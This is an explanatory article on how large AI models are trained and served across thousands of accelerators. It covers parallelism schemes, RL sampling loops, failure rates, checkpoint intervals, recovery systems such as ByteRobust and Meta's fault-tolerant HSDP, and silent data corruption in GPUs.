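# Distributed systems for training and serving large AI models, and what their design means for safety

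## How large models are trained and served across many machines

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and serving runs the finished model for users. For the largest models, companies spread both jobs over thousands of accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs and Google's TPUs) that do the arithmetic. Fast networks link these chips into a distributed system, a set of computers that complete a common task by exchanging messages.

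Large models have to be trained across many accelerators for memory reasons alone. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) calculates the memory needed to train Llama-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. The weights take up about 810 GB, the intermediate results of the calculation take up another 5,575 GB, and the other numbers kept in memory during training bring the total to nearly 13 terabytes. One of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators holds 192 GB, so holding all of this takes nearly seventy of them.

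Relying on so many machines raises three questions: what fails and whether anyone notices, how thousands of copies of a model that should be identical come to differ, and what the operator or an outsider can observe or halt. Engineers have a financial reason to ask the first, because idle accelerators are expensive, but all three matter for safety. A developer who tests one copy of a model and serves another relies on the two being the same. To keep a promise to stop a dangerous job, someone must be able to find every machine running it.

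### One training step

Training advances in steps, each of which updates the weights once from one batch of examples. Take a cluster with N replicas, a replica being one complete copy of the model, held by one machine or by a group of machines. At the start of a step all N replicas hold the same weights θ. The system splits the batch into N shares and gives each replica one. Replica i runs the model on its share, measures the error of the predictions, and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient gᵢ, which records for every weight how a small change would raise or lower the error. The replicas then average their gradients,

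ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and each applies the same update, θ ← θ − ηḡ, where η is a small number that sets the size of the change. (Optimizers in actual use, such as Adam, also scale the update by running statistics of past gradients, but every replica follows the same rule.)

The machines average their gradients using an operation called all-reduce. It is a collective operation, which means every machine in the group must take part. A common method arranges the accelerators in a ring. Each one cuts its gradient into chunks and passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk and passes the sum on. After one trip round the ring, each chunk has been fully summed on one accelerator, and a second trip carries the sums to all the others.

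Replicas that start a step with the same weights and apply the same update end with the same weights, so they stay identical without exchanging the whole model. But the all-reduce does not check that the weights matched beforehand, so if one replica's weights have drifted, its gradients still go into the average.

### Dividing the model as well as the data

This arrangement is called data parallelism, where every replica has all the weights and works on different data. Basic data parallelism wastes memory because each replica stores the same optimizer statistics. In fully sharded data parallelism, a common refinement, each accelerator stores only a slice of the weights and statistics, and collects the rest of a layer's weights when it needs them.

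Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across accelerators. Each accelerator multiplies by its own piece, and a collective operation combines the partial results after every layer. Because the accelerators must communicate many times within a step, engineers keep a tensor-parallel group on the fastest links, often inside one server.

In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators forms a stage that holds consecutive layers of the model. The batch passes through the stages in small portions, so the second stage can work on one while the first starts the next. Some stages are still idle at the beginning and end of each step, and if the layers are unevenly divided, the slowest stage delays the others.

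Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a small gating network sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a model of this type, has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Different accelerators hold different experts. This saves memory but requires an all-to-all exchange, in which every accelerator sends tokens to the others and later gets the results back. In DeepSeek-V3, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation, according to NVIDIA's Megatron Core report.

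Large jobs combine these forms. One 256-GPU configuration in the same report splits the matrices four ways, the layers four ways, and long texts two ways (context parallelism). Each replica therefore uses 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 GPUs, and the cluster holds eight replicas.

Distance decides which form goes where. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe the network on which Meta trained its Llama 4 models. Compared with two GPUs in the same rack, a message takes 7 times as long between racks in one zone, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Tensor parallelism therefore stays on the shortest links. Data parallelism can span buildings, because the replica groups need to average their gradients only at the end of a step. (Developers who want to spread a run over distant sites go further and exchange updates only once in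 many steps.)

### Why every machine waits for the slowest

A collective operation finishes when its last participant does. A step therefore takes as long as its slowest replica needs to compute its share, plus any communication the system cannot overlap with computing. Slowdowns affect more steps as the number of machines grows. If each machine independently has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a slowdown in any given step, 63% of steps on 10,000 machines will contain at least one.

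The delay also spreads through the layers of parallelism. One slow GPU delays its tensor-parallel group, which delays its pipeline stage and then its whole replica, and all the other replicas have to wait for that one at the all-reduce. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured the effect at ByteDance. For 3,079 training jobs from the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, they simulated how long the job would have run if like operations had all taken equal time. Compared with that ideal, 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower, and the worst wasted 45% of their allocated resources. Uneven splits of layers between pipeline stages, texts of unequal length, and pauses while a program cleaned up its memory were more often the cause than broken servers, which explained little of the slowdown.

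Developers could let the fast replicas run ahead or drop the updates of slow ones. Lin and colleagues note that most developers do neither because they fear the model would be less accurate.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning and tool use. Pretraining examples exist before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own during the run, which requires several programs working in a loop. A sampler generates answers to a set of prompts, usually several per prompt, and a grader scores them. The trainer then updates the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, and sends the new weights to the sampler for the next round.

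*Magistral* (2025), a report by the French company Mistral, gives a concrete example. Each answer is weighted in the update in proportion to r − μ, where r is its reward and μ is the mean reward of all the answers to the same prompt, so an answer counts as good only if it scores above that mean. The grader gave 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct solution, with small adjustments for length and language. For programming tasks, it ran the model's code against 20 tests. Where no automatic check like these exists, developers use a reward model, which scores answers, or have a language model act as judge. *WAR* (2026) lists both among the usual graders.

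The grader also runs as a service on a cluster, and it can crash. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a sensible rule: an answer that cannot be scored earns zero, but if the infrastructure was at fault, the system tries again. Without the retry, a correct answer could earn zero because the grader crashed, and the model could learn to treat that answer as wrong.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that the Chinese company Meituan runs on thousands of accelerators, estimates that sampling takes 50% to 80% of the time in each step. The longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median, so a loop that waits for all of them leaves most of the hardware idle. Many systems therefore let sampling and training overlap. At Mistral, the trainer sends new weights to the samplers in under five seconds while they are generating, so a single answer can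 come from several successive versions of the model. Prime Intellect's system, described in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), does the same but discards answers that span too many versions. Meituan's system keeps several versions running side by side, so that the same version starts and finishes each answer. If the trainer is at version v and version w wrote the answer, the system enforces v − w ≤ K, where K is a limit set by the operator.

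The trainer and sampler may split the model across their accelerators differently, so weights sent from one to the other must be converted between export and reloading, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The conversion is repeated at every update, and each time a bug in it can leave the sampler with a slightly different model from the trainer's.

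### The serving path

Serving uses much the same components as sampling, without the trainer. A user's request reaches a router, which picks one of many replicas. The replica's inference engine, the program that runs the model on accelerators and returns its output, handles the request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and stores the intermediate results in a key-value cache. Decoding then produces the answer token by token.

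Memory bandwidth limits decoding speed because the accelerator has to read the model's weights again for each new token. Batching helps because a single read can serve many requests at once, but the caches for all the requests in a batch must fit in memory. Some responses finish long before others, so serving engines use continuous batching, which starts a new request as soon as a slot is free.

Senghaas and colleagues built their sampling pool from servers with the same kind of interface that commercial services offer, and their experience shows why operators prefer independent replicas. Throughput soon stopped growing as they added machines to a single coordinated group, but it grew in proportion to the number of machines when they made each server independent and sent requests to each in turn.

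Training replicas synchronize through an all-reduce at every step, but independent serving replicas exchange nothing, so one of them could run old weights or different settings for weeks without affecting the others. The make-up of a batch also depends on who else is sending requests, which makes it harder to reproduce an output later.

### The control plane, and how large clusters have become

The control plane is the set of services that decide which jobs run, where, and with what permissions. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA ran the reinforcement learning for one recent model using Ray, a program that distributes tasks, on top of Slurm, a scheduler also used on supercomputers. Meta's scheduler places neighbouring parts of a job on nearby machines and lets users say how many GPUs they want in each rack, zone or building. Operators normally list and stop running jobs through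 the control plane, so its design matters a good deal for oversight.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest sites from satellite images and permits. In its database as of late November 2026, the largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It has the computing power of 1.475 million NVIDIA H100 chips and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is second in computing power, with the equivalent of 1.019 million H100s. The sites have fewer physical chips than these figures because a newer chip counts as more than one H100. Epoch AI found in June that the record for a single site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

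These numbers give an upper limit on what one job at one site could use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a site can run many jobs at once or serve several customers. The estimates can also be off by 40% or more. Detailed records of faults tend to come from much smaller systems. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs, and *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a Korean cluster with 504. Applying their fault rates to a million-chip site requires a large extrapolation.

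### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependability distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, such as a defective circuit or a bug. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces, such as a false number in a gradient. A failure occurs when the system no longer delivers what its users expect, as when the training run diverges or the served model gives bad answers. A fault can lie dormant for months. An error can disappear before it does any harm, or it can spread. Wan and colleagues warn that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every machine in the job, because the all-reduce mixes it into the average. The terms also depend on which level of the system is being described. A machine crash is a failure of the machine but a fault in the job. Many published reports use "failure" for all of these.

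Four classes of fault differ in how easy they are to detect. The easiest to deal with is a machine that stops. On Lablup's cluster, a GPU occasionally lost its internal connection to its server. The driver logged a numbered code, and the job could resume elsewhere from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything it needs to continue. A slow machine is harder to detect because it may not produce an error code. Operators repeatedly took two of the same cluster's machines, gpu074 and gpu119, out of service because training ran more slowly on them. They found these machines only by noticing that some sessions were slower than others.

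A machine can return wrong results while running at normal speed and reporting no errors, a fault usually called silent data corruption. Wan and colleagues traced one case to GPUs that miscalculated only with certain types of number, and only some of the time. Finding the machines took more than eight hours of stress testing.

A machine may send false messages because someone has set it up to do so. Computer scientists call any arbitrary behaviour by a machine, deliberate or not, a Byzantine fault. Deliberate faults seem more likely in projects that accept help from strangers than inside one company's building. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), trusted machines computed the model's updates using answers generated by untrusted machines around the world. A contributor to such a project could run a smaller, cheaper model and report that its text came from the current one. Spot checks that would expose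 a defective chip may miss this, because the contributor can run the correct model whenever a check seems likely.

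## Crashes, hangs and slow machines, and how a run recovers

### Why failures grow with scale

In synchronous training one stopped machine stops the whole job, so the chance of a failure grows with the number of machines. Suppose each machine fails independently, r times a day on average. A job on N machines then fails N × r times a day. Its mean time to failure (MTTF), the average time it runs before a fault interrupts it, is

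MTTF = 1 / (N × r).

A machine that fails once in five months sounds reliable. In a job with 2,000 such machines, though, something fails roughly every two hours.

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, Data Center Dynamics reported in 2024. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory another 72. Network switches and cables caused 35, and CPUs only two. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to step in significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its elapsed time on productive training, a measure called the effective training time ratio (ETTR).

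Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, fitted a failure model to 11 months of records from two Meta clusters. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand machines per day. At that rate, the mean time to failure would be 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for one on 131,072.

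These projections are rough. At 6.5 failures per thousand machine-days, a 1,024-GPU job should run for about 29 hours, more than three times as long as such jobs actually lasted. Llama 3 ran for 3.1 hours between interruptions, longer than the 1.8 hours projected for a job of its size. The failure rate on the same cluster also varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 within a year, as a driver bug, file-system trouble and bad network links came and went. New health checks made the rate appear to rise because they caught faults that had previously gone unnoticed.

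Some machines fail repeatedly, so failures are not fully independent. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 such machines by examining each machine's history of errors, repairs and failed jobs. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs (512 GPUs or more) from 14% to 4%.

More recent figures are better in some respects. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which works out to one every 2.6 hours. But newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as older A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

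### Removing suspects before finding the cause

Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded incidents in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance. They divide them into three kinds.

| Kind of incident | Most common forms | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software (19,968); overloaded CPU (6,095); CPU out of memory (5,567) | 39,687 | 72% |
| Implicit failure | Hang (5,506); loss of speed (442); invalid numbers (148) | 6,096 | 11% |
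| Manual restart | Change to code or data | 9,582 | 17% |

An explicit failure leaves an error message or exit code. ByteDance usually notices one within about a minute and finds the source in 2 to 15 minutes. Implicit failures are much harder to trace. In a hang, one machine never completes its part of a collective operation and the others wait for it. No new log entries appear until a timer runs out, typically after 30 or 60 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues point out that even then, the machine that reports the timeout may be working perfectly. Invalid numbers can indicate silent data corruption.

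Engineers often can't tell from the symptom whether hardware or software caused a failure. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance traced 41 illegal memory accesses to users' code and 21 to infrastructure. Infrastructure caused most of the hangs, 21 out of 26.

ByteDance designed ByteRobust, the system that manages these jobs, so that it can recover a job without first finding the exact cause of the failure. When a job hangs, ByteRobust collects a stack trace from every training process, which lists the functions the process was running. It groups identical traces and treats the largest groups as healthy. Then it looks for a parallel group, such as one pipeline, that the remaining processes share, evicts all the machines in that group, and restarts the job.

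Evicting a whole pipeline group removes mostly healthy machines. In a 9,600-GPU job, a group takes up eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. But losing six or seven healthy machines for a while wastes far less machine time than leaving about 1,200 idle during an investigation. After one hang, ByteRobust evicted six machines, and engineers then needed several days of stress tests to find that two had defective cores.

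Meta tries to locate faults more precisely. Its tool records which collective operations each GPU has started and finished, and uses this record to work out which GPU the whole job is waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Injected faults may be easier to locate than natural ones, so the two approaches are hard to compare.

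For most other faults, ByteRobust tries the simplest remedies first. If a health check clearly identifies one faulty machine, it evicts that machine. Otherwise it runs diagnostic tests, restarts the job unchanged in case the fault was temporary, and, if that fails, goes back to an earlier version of the code. Across 19 large jobs, direct eviction resolved 32.5% of failures, a plain restart 22.7%, and a return to earlier code 9.2%.

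ByteRobust replaces evicted machines with warm standbys, which are spare machines that have already passed their checks and loaded the necessary software. It uses past failure rates to decide how many to keep, aiming to have enough in 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that is only four. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, restarting with standbys was nearly 11 times as fast as resubmitting the whole job.

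Engineers also keep changing the code while a model trains. ByteRobust holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, or for a day by default, so that one restart can both recover the run and apply the changes. It stores every change in a database. Anyone who later wants to reconstruct how ByteDance trained a model will need that record, because no single version of the code produced the model.

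With these measures, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached an ETTR of up to 97%. ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in that job, including manual restarts, or about one every 12 hours. A 3% loss therefore works out to about 22 minutes per incident. That is very good when failures are half a day apart, but if they came every 14 minutes, losing 22 minutes to each would leave no time for training.

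### How often to save a checkpoint

A restarted job resumes from its last checkpoint, which must contain much more than the weights, and repeats every step it had taken since. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves fewer steps to repeat. Kokolis and colleagues use a classic formula by Young and Daly to find the best interval between checkpoints.

Let w be the time for which training pauses to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints, and M the MTTF. Saving takes up a share w/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it costs T/2 of repeated work, and this happens once in every period M. The total share of time lost is

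L(T) = w/T + T/(2M).

The first term falls as T grows, while the second rises. The minimum is where the derivative, −w/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero. Solving for T gives the best interval, and putting it back into L gives the loss:

T* = √(2wM)

L(T*) = √(2w/M).

The table below assumes that each checkpoint pauses training for 30 seconds. The last column shows the extra time lost if every restart takes five minutes.

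| MTTF | Best interval | Lost to saving and repetition | Extra loss from restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 hours | 22 minutes | 5% | 1% |
| 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 10% | 5% |
| 14 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 27% | 36% |

When a cluster has four times as many machines, the loss from restarts quadruples, while the loss from saving and repetition only doubles because it grows with the square root of the number of machines. Restart time therefore matters most on the largest clusters.

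This is a first-order formula, which holds only while the checkpoint interval and the restart time are both much shorter than the MTTF. At 14 minutes they are not. For long, high-priority jobs that hardly ever wait in a queue, Kokolis and colleagues give a fuller approximation,

ETTR ≈ (1 − (u + T/2)/M) / (1 + w/T),

where u is the restart time. With an MTTF of 14 minutes and no restart time, the ETTR comes to 76%, so the loss is nearer 24% than 27%. With a restart time of 13 minutes, the result is negative, which is impossible. By that point the job often fails again before it has finished restarting, and neither formula handles this properly. Both also assume that failures have nothing to do with checkpoints. If saving to a faulty file system is what crashes the job, each crash costs nearly a whole interval of work instead of half.

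One way to reduce the loss is to shorten the pause for each checkpoint. ByteRobust copies each GPU's part of the model into the server's ordinary memory while training continues, and sends a second copy to another machine when the network is idle. That machine is outside the first one's parallel groups, so evicting a group cannot destroy both copies. Wan and colleagues tested this on 16,384 GPUs with a checkpoint at every step. Training paused for 0.02 seconds each time, against 13 seconds for a common method that halts training while it saves, and the total overhead was below 1%. With a 0.02-second pause and an MTTF of 14 minutes, the formula gives a best interval of about six seconds. A step on Meta's largest cluster takes about 20 seconds, so it makes sense to save at every step.

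A job with both in-memory checkpoints and standbys still has to restart after a failure. Kim and colleagues timed the recovery of one such job on 64 GPUs. It took 88 seconds, including 53 to repeat lost work. If a failure came about every 14 minutes, these recoveries would use up 10.6% of the available time. Their system, Leto, keeps the current weights in memory that survives a crash of the training program, and keeps a second copy of the program ready to take over on the same GPUs. On up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems they tried. In simulation, it kept a 131,072-GPU job productive over 95% of the time.

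Leto only helps if the hardware still works after the crash, and estimates of how often this happens differ widely. A plain restart on the same machines was enough for 22.7% of failures at ByteDance, but for 73% in another study, of 256 GPUs. For a broken machine, *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a way to swap in a spare without restarting the whole job, using copies of the training state from every step. Rebuilding the network connections then takes up most of the recovery time.

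### Letting the rest of the run continue

Setting up those connections becomes a serious problem at 100,000 GPUs. In ordinary recovery, all machines stop and restart together. Salpekar and colleagues found that this took up to 10 minutes on 98,000 GPUs, even with standbys. Connecting the GPUs to one another took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. They estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, so a 10-minute recovery would leave only 8 productive minutes out of every 18, an ETTR of 44%.

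Meta's solution is to let the other replicas keep training when one fails. Si and colleagues explain that Meta's previous arrangement made this difficult because it spread a single copy of the weights and optimizer statistics over all the machines. In the new arrangement, called fault-tolerant hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP), each replica spreads a complete copy over its own GPUs, so losing a replica does not destroy any part of the model. Meta tested it with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, in four buildings.

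The other replicas detect a GPU failure when the all-reduce does not finish within 60 seconds. Each surviving replica then checks whether all its own GPUs have finished exchanging gradients. If so, it applies the update and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step without the failed replica. This can leave some survivors a step behind the others, and they catch up the same way a replica does when it returns from repair.

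NVIDIA's standard communication library fixes the members of a group at the start, so Meta wrote its own all-reduce that can add or drop a replica during the run. It does this by having CPUs manage the connections, while the GPUs combine the data. In tests, Meta's version was about as fast as NVIDIA's.

A repaired replica has to rejoin a run that has moved on without it. While the healthy replicas train on step n, it copies from them the weights and optimizer statistics as they stood at the end of step n − 1. It has not computed a gradient of its own, so it contributes zero. The all-reduce adds up the gradients,

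g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0,

and gives all twelve replicas the same sum. They therefore finish step n identical, and the healthy replicas normally do not have to wait.

Meta tested this once at full scale by killing one replica. Training stopped for about three minutes at the failure and for roughly another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. A power-management feature and a software bug each added 45 seconds to the first stall, and Meta has since found remedies for both. Salpekar and colleagues exclude those 90 seconds, which reduces the total stall time to about three minutes. They calculate an ETTR of 80%, counting time with eleven replicas as eleven-twelfths productive. With those 90 seconds included, the same calculation gives about 72%.

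The benefit also depends on how often failures happen. One every 18 minutes is close to what the 2024 rate of 6.5 per thousand machine-days implies. At the rate of 2.3 that Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a job on 100,000 would fail only about every 50 minutes. Ordinary recovery would then achieve 80%, and the fault-tolerant system about 93%. That is still a considerable improvement, though much smaller than the rise from 44% to 80% suggests. (The figures for ordinary recovery are somewhat generous, since they ignore the work that a job has to repeat from its last checkpoint.)

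Dropping a replica could affect what the model learns, because each update then uses fewer examples. The failed replica later resumes its data where it left off, so the run neither skips nor repeats any examples, but they arrive in a different order. To test this, Salpekar and colleagues trained small mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs, each using three billion weights at a time. In the harshest test, they twice removed three replicas at once, for 4,000 steps each time. The models' progress fluctuated more in the short term, but their errors on the training data and their results on four other sets of text were indistinguishable overall from those of an uninterrupted run. Making the updates smaller while replicas were missing reduced some of the fluctuation.

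The results are reassuring for small models, but the full-scale run was too short to show much about large ones. The researchers call it "questionable" whether the results of small experiments apply at scale. The four sets covered coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text, so they also give little evidence about safety-related behaviour.

### Slow machines

A slow machine may not trigger any of these recovery mechanisms, because the job keeps running, but it can still waste a lot of GPU time. Lin and colleagues estimate that slowdowns of all kinds wasted 10.4% of the GPU time in the ByteDance jobs they studied. A job with an MTTF of 1.8 hours loses about the same share to checkpoints in the example above.

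Faulty machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs. Those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slow job. An operator who looks only for bad hardware will therefore find the worst cases but miss most of the waste.

In 39.3% of jobs, most of the delay came from the last pipeline stage, which turns the model's internal results into predictions over the whole vocabulary. In one test, part of this calculation took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. Manually moving layers between stages made that job 9.9% faster. Texts of unequal length affected another 21.4% of the slow jobs. The computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of a text's length. A single text of 32,000 tokens therefore needs 32 times as much attention computation as 32 texts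 of 1,000 tokens, although the total number of tokens is the same.

The delays were similar from step to step, so engineers can find most of them by examining a small sample of steps. Larger jobs were not noticeably slower than smaller ones, perhaps because ByteDance's engineers watch the larger ones more closely. These findings may not apply everywhere. Lin and colleagues note that another study found that slow communication was the more common problem, and they attribute the difference partly to ByteDance's ample network.

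A slow machine can be hard to identify because the others slow down with it. Meta's tool adds up how long each GPU spends in collective operations. The slow one usually has the lowest total, because it arrives last and does not wait for the rest. ByteRobust instead compares stack traces every 10 seconds and, after five rounds, evicts the parallel group that was most often the outlier.

### Recovery in reinforcement learning

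In reinforcement learning, a full restart also throws away the answers that the samplers are still generating, some of which may have taken a long time. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes RobustRL, which restarts only the part that failed. If a trainer machine fails, the samplers keep generating answers while the trainer recovers, and if a sampler fails, RobustRL passes its unfinished work to the others.

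If sampling runs on separate machines from training, those machines can also replace failed training machines. RobustRL moves a sampling machine to the trainer, which can then restart without waiting for a new machine. The new machine joins the samplers later. This works only if both groups use the same type of hardware in the same data centre.

RobustRL saves a checkpoint at every step. If it saved less often, a restored trainer could have older weights than the samplers, and the system would have to go back and regenerate answers. Saving this often adds little time because a step of reinforcement learning can take minutes or hours, while the pause for a checkpoint lasts less than five seconds.

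Failures are harder to detect in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because an idle GPU in a sampler may be waiting for a reply from an outside tool, such as a search engine. RobustRL therefore checks whether a sampler's machine still responds only after the sampler has produced no text for 60 seconds. It monitors the trainer's GPUs for inactivity only during the training phase.

Chen and colleagues tested RobustRL on a 256-GPU cluster by training an eight-billion-weight model to solve mathematics problems and killing the trainer once every ten steps. RobustRL achieved an ETTR of over 80%, compared with 60% for ByteRobust, and finished 8.4% to 17.4% sooner. Failures are usually much rarer than this, and the comparison used a reduced version of ByteRobust that restarted jobs in place without replacing machines. But the ETTR also counts answers that ByteRobust had to generate a second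 time as productive work, which raises ByteRobust's score. Over 100 steps, the model's rewards followed a similar course with and without failures.

Automatic recovery needs a limit, because restarting cannot fix a bug that crashes the program at the same point every time. If a step fails twice, RobustRL restarts the whole task instead of only the trainer, so that engineers can check the code or return to an earlier version. Kokolis and colleagues found that without such a limit, one 1,024-GPU job on Meta's research clusters failed and went back into the queue 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. Automatic recovery can also bring back a job that an operator meant to stop for good.

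## Hardware that returns wrong results without an error

Recovery normally starts with a sign of trouble, such as an error code, a timeout or a drop in speed. Silent data corruption (SDC) gives no such sign, so the program continues with a wrong result. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes SDC from a crash, which ends the program abnormally, and from a detected unrecoverable error, where hardware or software detects the problem and stops the program before it spreads.

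Cosmic rays can cause silent data corruption (SDC) by flipping a bit in a healthy chip. Other causes are design flaws, manufacturing defects and wear. Most memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when a stored value has changed. These codes don't check arithmetic, so if a chip computes the wrong sum and stores it, they won't detect the error.

### How one wrong gradient reaches every replica

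Suppose one of N replicas computes a gradient that is wrong by an amount e. The all-reduce then produces ḡ + e/N instead of the correct mean gradient ḡ, and every replica uses that result to update its weights. The replicas finish the step with identical wrong weights, so comparing them afterwards does not reveal the error, and the next checkpoint contains it.

Dividing by N makes small errors negligible, but one flipped bit can cause an enormous error. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. A flipped fraction bit changes a number by at most half its value, but a flipped exponent bit can change it far more. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrainSDC* that flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same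 amount.

For example, a gradient of 0.001 has the exponent bits 01110101, numbered 7 to 0 from left to right. Flipping bit 7 multiplies the gradient by 2¹²⁸, to about 3.4 × 10³⁵. Averaging over a thousand replicas still leaves more than 10³². Flipping bit 6 divides the gradient by 2⁶⁴, which does little harm because the result is close to zero.

Developers usually limit large gradients by clipping. If the gradient's overall size ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies every entry by τ/‖g‖. When a hardware error makes one entry far too large, clipping prevents a huge update, but the corrupted entry still makes up most of the clipped gradient, and the correct entries shrink to almost nothing. If the corruption makes ‖g‖ infinite, the multiplier is zero. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that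 the step then discards every replica's work, and the optimizer keeps moving in the direction of earlier steps.

### Twenty-three defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters with confirmed silent data corruption (SDC). Ten had failed a stress test that used real training workloads. The other 13 had interrupted training jobs, and in such cases engineers tend to suspect the software first. In one job, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed a few operations later because two arrays had different sizes. The code at the point of the crash was correct, so the error message pointed engineers to the wrong place.

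Another job had unexplained spikes in its loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 were normal. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps. A bug in the code would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the machines offline to check.

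Only 25% of the faults appeared during testing before deployment, so testing chips only when they are new would miss most of them. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made them more and more often. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

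The GPUs' own monitoring was no help. Temperatures, clock speeds, performance counters and memory-error counts all looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs.

Many of the GPUs failed only on certain operations or numbers. Zheng and colleagues tested four of them on matrix multiplication in several number formats. All four gave correct results in bfloat16, but each failed in at least one of the two higher-precision formats, 32-bit and 64-bit. Another GPU made errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. A stress test would miss these faults if it used only formats or inputs that the chips handled correctly.

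The error rates also varied widely. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time engineers replayed the workload that had exposed the fault, while others did so as rarely as once in a hundred million replays. If a GPU errs with probability p in each replay, it passes k replays in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. A GPU with the rarest of these faults would therefore have a 99% chance of passing a million replays in a row.

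### Replaying the job to find the chip

ByteDance built SDCHunter, which looks for a faulty GPU by replaying the job that went wrong with the same model, checkpoint and data. Two healthy GPUs running the same calculation on the same input should produce identical bits, so any difference points to a fault. This works only if the software is deterministic, which ByteDance achieved with almost no loss of speed.

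Rerunning a smaller version of the job and watching the loss is a poor way to find a defective GPU, although it would take less compute. In one test, changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. Checking every operation is also impractical, because it makes the job take nearly eight times as long. Heavy monitoring made two of the defective GPUs produce errors less often, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

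SDCHunter avoids these problems by searching in two phases. In the first, it splits the cluster's replicas into two halves and gives both the same batches. It computes a short fingerprint of the numbers each pipeline stage passes to the next, and compares the fingerprints between the halves. If two replicas disagree and there is no majority, a third replica on spare machines breaks the tie. This takes fewer than 100 steps. SDCHunter then removes the suspicious group of machines, and the job resumes from the last verified checkpoint within an hour.

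In the second phase, SDCHunter replays the faulty step outside the training job, on both the suspicious group and a healthy one, and compares their results layer by layer. The first difference identifies the operation that went wrong and the GPU that ran it. This also takes less than an hour, whereas engineers used to need several days.

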